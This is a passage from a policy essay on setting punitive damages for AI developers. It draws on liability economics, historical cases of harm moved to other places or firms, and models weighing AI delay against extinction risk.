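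However long the lag is, it would have to make a model ten times less dangerous to offset the tenfold difference in care between a developer facing correct awards and one facing none. That is plausible for a capability that only the newest models have, such as finding serious flaws in well-defended software, but the lag reduces the danger much less for anything last year's models could already do. If high awards slow only the leading American developers, the others catch up, so the lag shrinks and r rises over time.

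### What developers have done so far

Companies often warn that they will leave. When California considered S.B. 1047 in 2024, a bill that would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm, OpenAI wrote that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's author answered that it applied to any large developer doing business in California, wherever its offices were. The governor vetoed the bill. No leading developer appears to have left since California adopted S.B. 53 in 2025, but that law caps penalties at $1 million, so it is a weak test of how companies would respond to a billion-dollar award. New York's frontier-model law does not take effect until January 2027.

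Companies have more often withheld a product from a place than moved out of it. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models that handle images as well as text in the European Union, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, barred people and companies based in the Union from using the model directly. When Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, the maker of the therapy chatbot Ash stopped offering it there.

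The closest parallel to tort awards is a 2008 Illinois law that lets people sue companies for $1,000 or more for each misuse of biometric data such as face scans. In 2018 Google left Illinois out when it released a feature that matched selfies to paintings, and Sony does not sell its face-recognising robot dog in the state. Neither company moved, since moving would not have exempted it from the law.

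These examples suggest that high awards would change where developers sell before they changed where developers work. A company can give up sales in Illinois much more easily than sales in the whole United States, so a national rule should lead developers to withhold fewer products than a state rule would. But if developers did sell risky products only abroad, near-misses there would mostly not lead to American awards, and the developers' position would resemble the lower rows of the table.

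### Lead batteries in Mexico

The best-known fear about strict rules is that dirty industries will move to poor countries. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) describes a case where this happened. In January 2009 the United States cut the permitted concentration of lead in outdoor air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico left its limit at 1.5. Most of the American plants that exceeded the new limit recycled used car batteries, a process that gives off a lot of lead.

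The researchers compared air monitors near plants where the new limit was binding with monitors near plants that already met it. The limit cut lead concentrations near the first group by about 44%. Exports of used batteries to Mexico were steady before the change and had quadrupled by the end of 2014. Value added at Mexican recycling plants grew by 243% between 2008 and 2013, while it fell by about 2% in comparable industries.

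To measure the harm, the researchers compared babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a Mexican plant with babies whose mothers lived two to four miles away. Close to the plants, the share of babies with low birthweight rose by two percentage points, from 9.5%. In hospitals that mainly serve poorer families, it rose by almost five points, from 12.8%.

The design is strong because the American rule changed suddenly, for reasons unrelated to Mexican health. The cost that prompted the move was small, by one estimate $9.6 million a year in total for 14 American plants. But the study's main findings don't compare the gains near American plants with the losses near Mexican ones, so they don't show whether total harm rose. On paper, Mexico's limit was the same as the old American one. If lead levels in practice had matched it, r would have been 1 and total harm would not have risen. But levels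 near Mexican plants may well have exceeded the limit, and few people measured them.

The case also seems unusual. Tanaka and colleagues report that earlier researchers found pollution moving between regions of the United States, but that the few good studies of moves from rich to poor countries found little movement. One concluded that American clean-air rules increased companies' investment abroad without sending it disproportionately to developing countries. The World Bank wrote in 2020 that strict environmental rules had not led to large relocations.

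A battery recycler that moves to Mexico no longer pollutes American air or answers to American law, but an AI developer that moves abroad and keeps selling to Americans can still harm them and remains liable for that harm. The comparison fits better when the harm moves too, as when a developer stops selling a risky service to Americans and offers it only in countries where nobody will sue.

### Handing the risk to a small firm

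Moving work to a firm that can't pay is often easier than moving it abroad. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Inspectors later found Kepone dust across the plant's floor, and fumes from the plant sometimes stopped traffic nearby. Alberini and Austin (1999) recount in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* that the Environmental Protection Agency fined the small company $3.8 million, which it never paid because it was worth $32. A federal judge fined Allied more than $13 million in 1976 because it had also polluted a river itself.

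In the running example, higher awards make such a transfer more attractive. Suppose the parent could have a subsidiary with $5 million release the model instead. With a 10% chance of a near-miss, the subsidiary expects to lose at most $500,000, so it spends the minimum of $1 million on safety and bears $1.5 million in total. The parent would have borne $20 million under correct awards and $40 million under awards four times too high. If setting up the subsidiary and giving up control of the product cost the parent $25 million, it would keep the work under correct awards and hand it over under the higher ones. Expected harm would then be $100 million, compared with $10 million under correct awards. Courts can sometimes make a parent pay damages owed by a subsidiary that it deliberately underfunded, but they seldom do.

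Economists have found signs that liability moves work to smaller firms in hazardous industries. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) studied jobs that expose workers to substances that cause disease years later. A company can hand such tasks to a small firm, which may have closed by the time anyone falls ill. The paper linked changes in liability rules to substantial changes in the number of small corporations entering risky sectors of the American economy between 1967 and 1980. But it measured the entry of small firms rather than accidents, and other things changed for hazardous employers in those years, including the start of federal workplace safety regulation in 1970.

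Between 1987 and 1995, the number of American states that held polluters strictly liable for cleaning up lesser waste sites rose from 27 to 40. Alberini and Austin compared the severity of chemical spills across states and years. At first they found no benefit from strict liability, perhaps because states with bad spills were the most likely to adopt it. After allowing for that, they found that strict liability made spills less severe.

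They also found a pattern consistent with large companies passing their riskier processes to small ones, and thought this was widespread. Another version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* adds that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without necessarily growing in number. If both results are right, s was above zero but below the limit, because total severity still fell. The finding depends on how well their model explains why states chose strict liability, which is hard to verify.

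A more recent example comes from the oil industry, where owners must eventually plug their wells, which costs money and earns nothing. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue American oil and gas wells are especially likely to pass to low-revenue companies. Wells that change hands go on producing similar amounts but are less likely to be plugged. Some of these sales may move old wells to specialists who run them cheaply, but that wouldn't explain why fewer get plugged.

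Work can also move to more careful firms. A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas producers to carry cover for environmental damage that exceeded their own assets. Insurers charged more to companies with poor records or little money. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), violations of water-protection rules by small drillers fell noticeably after the law, while those by large drillers hardly changed. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market.

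*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019), the study behind that account, found that most of the lost production went to larger firms with better environmental records, so r in the condition was below 1 for the work that moved. Some expensive drilling also stopped, and it may not have been worth its cost to society. The law shifted production by requiring every producer to be able to pay, which awards alone don't do. Producers also couldn't escape the law by moving the work abroad, because the wells were in Texas.

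Small firms are unlikely to take over training the most advanced models because it costs too much, but they can easily take over later steps, such as adapting a model to a risky use and selling it. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer normally shouldn't have to pay for harm caused by a customer's careless adaptation of its model. That rule would protect useful partnerships, but it would also give a rich developer a reason to leave its riskiest applications to companies that couldn't pay large damages.

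Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, would close part of this gap. When an AI system does something that would be a tort if a person did it, the injured person could recover damages from the developer, provided that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. But if a thinly funded company that adapted the model could have foreseen the harm, the injured person would have to seek damages from that company or prove that the developer was negligent.

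### Rules about who may sell

Governments can reduce s directly by letting developers sell to their residents only if they can be held liable in court. The United States could require any developer that sells to Americans to accept the jurisdiction of American courts and keep enough assets in the country to pay an award. The European Union's AI Act is a small step in this direction. It applies to models sold in the Union wherever their developers are based, and requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative there. Most commercial developers would probably comply with an American rule because the market is so valuable, but a company that gives its model weights away would have little reason to.

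Trade rules can also limit where work goes. Most countries have ratified a convention that restricts trade in hazardous waste with countries that haven't. The United States hasn't ratified it, so it could legally send its used batteries only to Canada and Mexico, with which it had separate agreements. This kept the batteries out of countries where controls may have been even weaker than Mexico's, but it didn't protect people living near the Mexican plants.

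Weil told Filan that a worldwide ban on advanced AI would be extraordinarily difficult to enforce, and that liability is open to some of the same criticism but is a "much easier lift". A country can make developers pay for harm to its own residents without other countries' consent, whereas a ban fails if one capable country stays out.

The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* addresses the objection that Chinese companies would carry on if everyone in Silicon Valley paused, and argues for an agreement between the US and Chinese governments. Such an agreement could lower r as well as s if it committed both sides to similar precautions. High awards would then be less likely to backfire, but they would also be less needed.

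The work might also move to a government. Weil acknowledges that private lawsuits become less effective if states take over development as AI becomes more powerful, and American law bars punitive damages against the federal government.

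## Comparing what delay loses with what catastrophe loses

Awards that are too high can postpone AI's benefits even if no work moves to another developer, and awards that are too low leave a greater chance of catastrophe. The earlier examples compared these losses for single projects with a known dollar value. For AI as a whole, the comparison depends on how much a life is worth relative to extra income, whether AI would lengthen lives, and whether to count people who don't exist yet.

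### Two break-even sums

American regulators value a life at $10 million, which makes the lives of 8 billion people worth $80,000 trillion. Suppose delaying AI by a year would cost the world $1 trillion, a little under 1% of its annual output. The delay would pay for itself if it cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 80,000, or 0.00125 percentage points. Even if the delay cost a full year of world output, roughly $110 trillion, a cut of 0.14 percentage points would cover it.

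The $10 million figure reflects how Americans trade money against small risks to themselves, and people in poorer countries would give up fewer dollars for the same safety. That doesn't change the result much, since the break-even cut is still only 0.0125 points at $1 million per life. More seriously, the calculation counts AI's benefits only as money, although AI might also save lives.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lose 6 million lives. To save as many lives as it lost, the delay would have to cut extinction risk by 6 million in 8 billion, or 0.075 percentage points, which is sixty times the first threshold.

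This calculation counts all deaths equally, but most people who die in a given year are old. If AI gave each of them ten more years, while extinction took forty from the average person, the threshold would fall to about 0.02 points. If AI could prevent every death, the threshold would rise to 0.75 points. The calculation also leaves out income, future generations, and outcomes that people might consider worse than death. Both calculations assume that delay reduces the risk.

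### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models a planner who weighs growth against extinction. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones admits he made up the risk figure. He values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the planner uses the AI. If the risk were 2%, the equivalent loss would be 12% and the planner would never use it.

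As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to another 10% of consumption. The planner stops using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which here measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as consumption rises. With a risk aversion of 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. The planner then uses the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and the planner stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

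In a second model, the planner takes the whole risk at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that Jones's planner would accept in exchange for each of three versions of AI.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
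| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of catastrophe, because extra consumption can improve well-being only up to a limit. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because the gain and the potential loss are both in years of life. The two break-even sums differ for a similar reason.

Jones's planner can't make the AI safer or wait until someone else does, and he acknowledges that waiting might be best. He also notes that the model treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equal to a 10% chance of extinction. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, and weighting it that way would lower every figure in the table.

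Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), is closer to the problem of setting an award because it assumes that AI will arrive and considers only how much to spend on safety. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual U.S. output per person. Jones points out that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

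In his baseline case, AI carries a 1% chance of extinction at the end of a ten-year period, and safety work could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's output on safety would achieve half of this maximum reduction. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output each year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only the lives of people alive today. Adding one future generation of the same size raises the best share to 29.5%.

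Nobody knows how effective safety spending would be, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best share of output to spend on safety averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. The large figures therefore depend on the assumption that there is useful safety work to fund.

### Longer lives and the best time to launch

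The philosopher Nick Bostrom arrives at much higher acceptable risks because he counts the very long lives that AI might make possible. His working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about another 1,400 years on average. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

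These limits compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets the risk fall while people wait, at the cost of those who die in the meantime. His formula for the best wait in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the chance of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), and m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400). If the answer is negative, the best policy is to launch at once. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people should wait about eight months when the risk is 20%, and 9.4 years when it is 50%. When it is 5%, they shouldn't wait at all.

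A death rate of 1 in 40 means that 200 million people die each year, more than three times the actual number. Bostrom picked the rate to match 40 years of remaining life, but it overstates deaths during a short delay because much of the world's population is young. With the actual rate of 0.75%, the best wait at a 20% risk rises from eight months to about eleven years, or somewhat less allowing for people aging during the wait. His advice to launch quickly therefore depends heavily on a simplified death rate that he doesn't vary in this basic model.

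Discounting, which gives less weight to benefits further in the future, also favours waiting. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 3% annual discount rate lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years. It also lowers the 97% limit to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much. However, if life after superintelligence would be twice as good, the best policy at a 20% risk is again to launch at once. A small amount of risk aversion about length of life changes that to a wait of about a year. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, which suggests that many people are more cautious than his model assumes.

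People would also disagree about timing because they face different risks. Bostrom expects people who are old, sick or poor to prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones likewise finds that people with low consumption should accept more risk in exchange for growth. A jury that used a single value for everyone's willingness to gamble would overlook this conflict.

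### Whether future people count

If future people count, extinction becomes a much larger loss, while a delay harms them very little. If humanity would otherwise have a hundred more generations of 8 billion people, the lives calculation still has a year's delay losing 6 million lives, but extinction loses 808 billion. The cut in extinction risk at which the delay breaks even therefore falls from 0.075 to about 0.0007 percentage points.

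Bostrom says he doesn't think only existing people's interests matter, and that he is working out what follows from one part of a more complicated view. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, critics called this focus on existing people misleading. One argued that the conclusion follows almost automatically once the model ignores everyone who might live later. Another pointed out that existing people have wishes that life expectancy can't capture, such as for their children to be happy or for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that governments also spend little on the distant future, and that their conduct looks more like helping current citizens than like giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

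Both sides have a point, since governments plan decades ahead for nuclear waste and climate change but also leave much of their debt to people not yet born. The critics' case doesn't require giving those people equal weight, though. If living people would pay more to prevent the end of humanity than to save only themselves, a count of their own interests should include the extra amount.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley think governments don't need to settle the dispute. The argument from the number of possible future people implies that the present generation should make extreme sacrifices to reduce extinction risk, and they say democratic governments can't accept that. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending against catastrophes. The $80,000 trillion in the first sum, for example, covers only living people.

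Giving weight to future people doesn't always favour caution, however. When Jones gave them nearly full weight and assumed that AI would make everyone immensely rich without lengthening lives, his planner with a risk aversion of 2 accepted at most a 3.1% risk of catastrophe. If AI also halved the death rate, the planner accepted up to 91%. Longer lives for every later generation are worth a great deal, and in the model people can get them only by taking the risk.

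But the planner in that case chooses between AI now and no AI ever. If humanity built the same AI a year later, nearly everyone in future generations would still get the longer lives. The main losers would be the people who died during that year, so the 91% figure doesn't show how much risk is worth accepting to avoid a delay.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) assumes that only humanity's survival matters. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as each year of delay improves the chance of surviving the launch by more than the risk that another danger, such as nuclear war, ends civilisation that year. If a year's delay would raise the chance of surviving the launch from 90% to 91%, and other dangers carry a 0.1% risk over that year, humanity should wait. Even so, Binder was surprised at how easily the model led to accepting risks of a few percent.

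### Learning about a danger before spreading it

The comparison changes again if people can learn how dangerous AI is while deciding how widely to use it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman divide the economy into sectors that can each switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, some sectors that have adopted it may be unable to switch back. They suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to remove language models even after learning that the models harm students.

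Acemoglu and Lensman's rule compares this year's gain from switching with the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. Suppose a sector produces $100 a year with the old technology and $120 with the new one. If the new technology proves harmful, the sector does $240 of harm a year, and there is a 50% chance that it can't switch back. A harmful technology has about a 10% chance each year of being found harmful. The planner discounts the future at 5%. The old technology grows by 1% a year and the new one by 3%.

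A sector that gets stuck loses $2,500 in old production and suffers $6,000 in future net harm, a total of $8,500. The planner should adopt the technology this year only if the chance that it is harmful is below 4.7%. If the new technology grows by 4% instead, the net harm grows faster, the total loss rises to $14,500, and the threshold falls to 2.8%. The planner should therefore adopt the faster-growing technology more slowly, even though the planner is indifferent to risk.

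That result depends on harm rising in proportion to the technology's power and exceeding its benefits. The model also subtracts harm from output dollar for dollar, which fits disinformation or cyberattacks better than extinction. And it assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed however many sectors adopt the technology, so they learn even if none do. If they learned mainly from accidents in use, they would learn little during a complete halt, and cautious use in sectors that could switch back would be better.

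Firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the harm. In the model, separate taxes for each sector can correct this, but a uniform tax generally can't. Punitive damages scaled to N resemble the separate taxes because a developer would owe more for a risky use than for a safe one.

### When delay does not reduce the risk

In Bostrom's model, if safety work makes no progress, waiting is pointless unless the risk is so high that nobody should ever launch. He expects safety researchers to learn fastest just after they get the finished system to study, so a pause of months or a few years is most useful then. Each year of a long delay before that point would improve safety less and lose as many lives.

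Houlden's *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024) reaches a less settled conclusion. It extends Jones's model by adding growth without AI and the option of pausing to make AI safer. Houlden later found an error in the calculations of the best pause, and the corrected code showed that pausing was best under some assumptions. Errors in models of this kind can easily lead to the wrong advice about timing.

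A badly designed pause could increase the danger. Bostrom lists several ways this could happen, such as development continuing in secret or in military programs, or better chips and algorithms accumulating during the pause and making progress jump when it ends. He prefers that a leading developer use part of its lead for safety work, since that kind of pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. His paper doesn't estimate how likely these failures are, so they are reasons to examine a particular policy rather than evidence that delay usually backfires.

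### What an award changes

A punitive award changes how much one developer spends on safety and when it releases one model, not whether the world gets AI. So the break-even calculations, which compare a small delay with a small change in risk, are much more useful than the 97% and 4.9% limits.

Suppose the 1-in-100,000 catastrophe in the running example were extinction. With correct awards, the developer would spend at least $10 million on safety, which cuts the risk to 1 in a million. That reduction of 0.0009 percentage points would save 72,000 expected lives, worth $720 billion. One developer's delay to one release would rarely cost $720 billion, because customers could keep using older models and rivals' products. But if AI as a whole could prevent 6 million deaths a year, a year's delay to a release that accounted for more than 1.2% of that benefit would lose more lives than it saved.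 Safety work that costs money but takes no extra time avoids the losses from delay, and its $10 million cost is trivial compared with $720 billion.

Awards also directly affect when a developer releases a model. Suppose that, after the right amount of safety spending in the original example, three more months of testing would cut expected harm from $10 million to $5 million and cost the developer $3 million in sales. The developer would wait if k were above 0.6. At k = 4, it would wait even if the delay cost it $19 million, to avoid only $5 million in expected harm. Even with correct awards, a developer ignores what other people lose by waiting, so it may test for too long if the model would save many lives.

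Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that taxing developers for the harm they risk doesn't produce the best outcome when developers disagree about the danger and the regulator can't observe what they believe.

Disagreements about values affect the award through N, and moderate ones do limited damage. At $10 million per life, a 1-in-100,000 risk of extinction makes N $800 billion. If risk falls in proportion to safety spending, as before, the best amount to spend is $894 million. Suppose society should also count one future generation, which triples N as it does in Jones's calculation, but juries count only the living. The developer then spends $894 million instead of $1.55 billion, and the total cost is about 15% above the lowest possible. If juries ignored a hundred future generations that deserved equal weight, the total cost would be about five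 times the lowest possible.

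## Whether to err on purpose in one direction

Weil writes in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that developers should expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause. That aim leans neither high nor low. But when experts disagree about N by a factor of a hundred, a jury that shares it still needs a rule for turning many possible figures into one.

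### The average is already a high estimate

Suppose that after $1 million of safety work, the developer's expected uninsurable harm is equally likely to be $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion. For simplicity, suppose also that a near-miss is certain, so the right award equals N. The median is $100 million and the mean is $370 million.

If the developer spends $x million on safety, the expected harm is 10/x, 100/x or 1,000/x, which averages 370/x. Society's average cost is therefore x + 370/x, and the best award makes the developer behave as though the harm were 370/x. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what happens when juries use each figure.

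| Figure used for N | Safety spending | Average social cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (lowest) | 3.2 | 120.2 |
| 100 (median) | 10 | 47 |
| 370 (mean) | 19.2 | 38.5 |
| 1,000 (highest) | 31.6 | 43.3 |

Basing damages on the mean also leads the developer to make the right decision about whether to go ahead at all, because the developer then expects to bear $38.5 million, the project's average cost to society. This holds however well safety spending works, because uncertainty about the size of the risk affects the total cost only through its average.

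The best figure lies far above the middle one because the same proportional error costs society more when the true risk is higher. For a given true risk, awards too high and too low by the same ratio cost society the same amount. But if a jury charges $100 million and the right figure was $10 million, society loses $4.7 million. If the right figure was $1 billion, society loses $46.8 million, about ten times as much.

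A jury that uses the mean will set damages too high in two of the three cases. Anyone who wants a further safety margin needs a reason that the mean doesn't already account for.

A court also has to say explicitly that it wants the mean. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared a statistician, who always forecast the true mean, with a pessimist, who always forecast 0.05. The pessimist had a slightly smaller average error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the value was well below its mean on most days. When Gneiting squared the errors, which makes large misses count for much more, the statistician did much better, with 5.07 against 7.61. The median is the best forecast by the first measure, and the mean is the best by the second. Forecasters asked only for their "best" estimate may give either. An expert witness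 might do the same with N, and in this example the two answers differ by $270 million.

### Choosing a percentile instead

Another rule assumes that each dollar of shortfall in an award costs society a, and each excess dollar costs b. Raising the award by a dollar then saves a if the right award is higher and wastes b if it isn't. So the court should keep raising the award until the chance that it is already high enough reaches a/(a + b). If a shortfall costs four times as much as an excess, the court should choose the 80th percentile of its probability distribution for the right award. If they cost the same, it should choose the median. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) gives the same rule for firms that predict their sales.

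With three equally likely figures, the 80th percentile is $1 billion. Any ratio of a to b above two gives the same answer, while any ratio between a half and two gives $100 million, so a small change of opinion about the ratio can change the award tenfold. A wider spread of possible figures would make the answer change more smoothly, but the median would still not reflect the size of the highest figure. If that figure were $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the mean would rise from $370 million to about $3.4 billion, while the median would stay at $100 million. For catastrophes, most of the expected harm may lie in the highest third of possible figures.

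The two rules differ because the percentile rule assumes that every dollar of error in a given direction does the same harm. In the running model, larger errors do more harm per dollar, so the mean is a better choice than the median. If the court charges $100 million when it should have charged $110 million, the waste is about $24,000, or a quarter of a cent per missing dollar. If it should have charged $1 billion, the waste is about five cents per missing dollar. The percentile rule would be better only if someone could show that harm grows in proportion to the size of the error, at one rate for awards that are too high and another for awards that are too low.

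### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Extinction is irreversible, and so is publishing a model's weights. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that someone deciding on an irreversible project should count what she might learn by waiting. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action.

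Suppose releasing a model brings society $20 million in the first year. In the second year it brings $100 million if the model is safe, but does $500 million of net harm if it isn't, and there is a 10% chance that it isn't. Releasing it now is worth 20 + 90 − 50, or $60 million. If a year's research would settle whether the model is safe, waiting is worth 90% of $100 million, or $90 million, so society should wait. Someone who ignored the research would value waiting at only $40 million and release at once. The $50 million difference between the two values of waiting is the quasi-option value.

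Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this value is never negative and doesn't depend on risk aversion. It is the same as the value to a business of being able to delay building a factory until it knows the future price of the product. So irreversibility is a sound reason to wait, even for a planner who cares only about average outcomes.

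The value of waiting to learn more is a much weaker reason for a bigger award. A developer that keeps the gains from its release and is charged for the full expected harm would get $60 million from releasing now and $90 million from waiting, so it would wait without a surcharge. If the court added $50 million to the charge for an early release, it would count the value of waiting twice. Suppose the first year's gain were $60 million instead of $20 million. Releasing now would then be worth $100 million, $10 million more than waiting, but the surcharge would still make the developer wait. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) agree with a critic that nobody can estimate this value separately and add it on. A properly done analysis already includes it.

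If a rival would take the whole market during the year's delay, however, waiting is worth nothing to the developer, so it would release the model for its $60 million. A higher award could make it wait, but society gains only if the rival faces the same award and waits too. This may be the best reason in the literature on irreversibility for adding a margin to the award, but it depends as much on competition as on irreversibility.

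The case for waiting also assumes that people learn while they wait. Fisher and Hanemann contrast a company that has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast with someone who can study a forest's plants for medical uses without cutting down the forest. They thought cases like the forest were more common in environmental decisions. If a danger can be discovered only through use, the case for allowing some use is stronger.

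In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans works this out for AI in a two-period model. Suppose adopting AI everywhere brings benefits of 1 in each period and does damage of 5 if it is harmful, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 20%. If people learn only by using AI and can stop when it proves harmful, they should adopt it fully at any chance up to about 32%, because what they learn in the first period justifies some expected loss. (The formula for this limit in the January 2024 draft has a sign reversed and would give 46%. The 32% comes from the draft's expression for welfare.) If they can't stop, full adoption is best only up to about 12%, and at 20% they should adopt AI halfway.

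Learning through use therefore supports leniency towards a model that its developer can switch off and caution towards published weights, rather than one multiplier for every case. Gans's model also fits catastrophic risks badly, because there might be no sign of the damage before it happens. Near-misses weaken this objection, since they can reveal a danger while causing only bearable harm.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning through use with learning through time, and assumes that scaling up can't be undone. Of all the charges and limits a regulator might impose on a firm that cares less about harm, or more about gains, than society does, the one with the best worst case is a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, revised as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose itself. If the firm goes more slowly, it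 has probably learned something worrying, so society loses nothing by letting it. When harm may be irreversible, this result favours limiting speed over setting a price deliberately too high, at least for a regulator that cares mostly about the worst case. A court awarding damages after an injury can't impose such a limit, though Florida has asked a court to impose something similar on OpenAI.

Precaution can also do irreversible harm. The OECD notes that a policy's costs, as well as its benefits, may be irreversible, as with spending on equipment that has only one use. A research team that breaks up after a large award may never form again, and patients may die waiting for a drug.

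### Precaution against the worst case

The law professor Cass Sunstein made the best-known criticism of precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a rule against every action that might do serious harm would also forbid most precautions, since they might do serious harm too. But in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he defended special precautions against catastrophes, for three reasons. People often underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And sometimes nobody can put a probability on the worst outcome.

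The first reason supports raising a low estimate to the average but not above it. The second applies much more to legislatures than to juries, which don't pay for the precautions their awards lead to. Only the third could justify going higher, because without probabilities there is no average to use.

A jury in that position might prepare for the worst case and charge $1 billion. The developer would expect to bear $63.2 million, so it would drop every project worth between $38.5 million and $63.2 million to it. The other people those projects would have helped are the victims of precaution that Sunstein had in mind, and they are hard to see because they have no injury to identify them by.

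A less drastic way to decide without probabilities is to choose the award whose largest possible mistake is smallest. In the example, charging $100 million could cost society $46.8 million more than the best choice would have, and charging $1 billion could cost it $25.6 million more. Charging about $300 million limits that extra cost to $11.6 million. A jury that assigned no probabilities to the three figures but wanted to avoid a big mistake in either direction would therefore choose an award slightly below the mean, so not knowing the probabilities doesn't by itself justify charging for the worst case.

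Sunstein's comparison of precaution with insurance suggests another argument for erring high. Householders pay more than their expected loss to insure against fire, so society might reasonably pay more than the expected harm to avoid a catastrophe. That is right, but it belongs in the estimate of the catastrophe's cost. If a loss of $10 trillion would do more than ten times the damage of a loss of $1 trillion, the jury should value it accordingly when it works out N, and should not then double the award for the same reason.

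### Fat tails and tiny probabilities

The average loss from some risks is hard to estimate or doesn't exist. This can happen when the distribution of losses has a fat tail, meaning that very large losses are much more likely than ordinary experience would suggest. Suppose a $1 trillion loss has a 1-in-1,000 chance, and each loss ten times larger is one-fifth as likely. The first loss adds $1 billion to the expected harm, the next adds $2 billion, the next $4 billion, and so on, so the total grows without limit.

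In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman argued that people who learn about a risk from limited data should expect a fat tail, because they can't be sure how widely outcomes vary. If losing almost everything is also unboundedly bad, expected harm becomes infinite and the usual cost-benefit analysis gives no answer. Weitzman accepted that something must limit the loss in practice, but thought the answer would then depend mainly on that limit, about which economists know very little.

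William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events* (2011) that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and people are so averse to very low consumption that they would pay almost anything to avoid the slightest chance of it. People don't treat the risk of asteroids that way. Robert Pindyck showed in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, avoiding a thin-tailed risk can be worth more than avoiding a fat-tailed one, so the shape of the tail doesn't determine how much to spend. He and Ian Martin added in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that society faces many possible disasters at once. Paying to avoid one leaves less money for the others, so a project that looks worthwhile on its own may not be worthwhile when considered with the rest.

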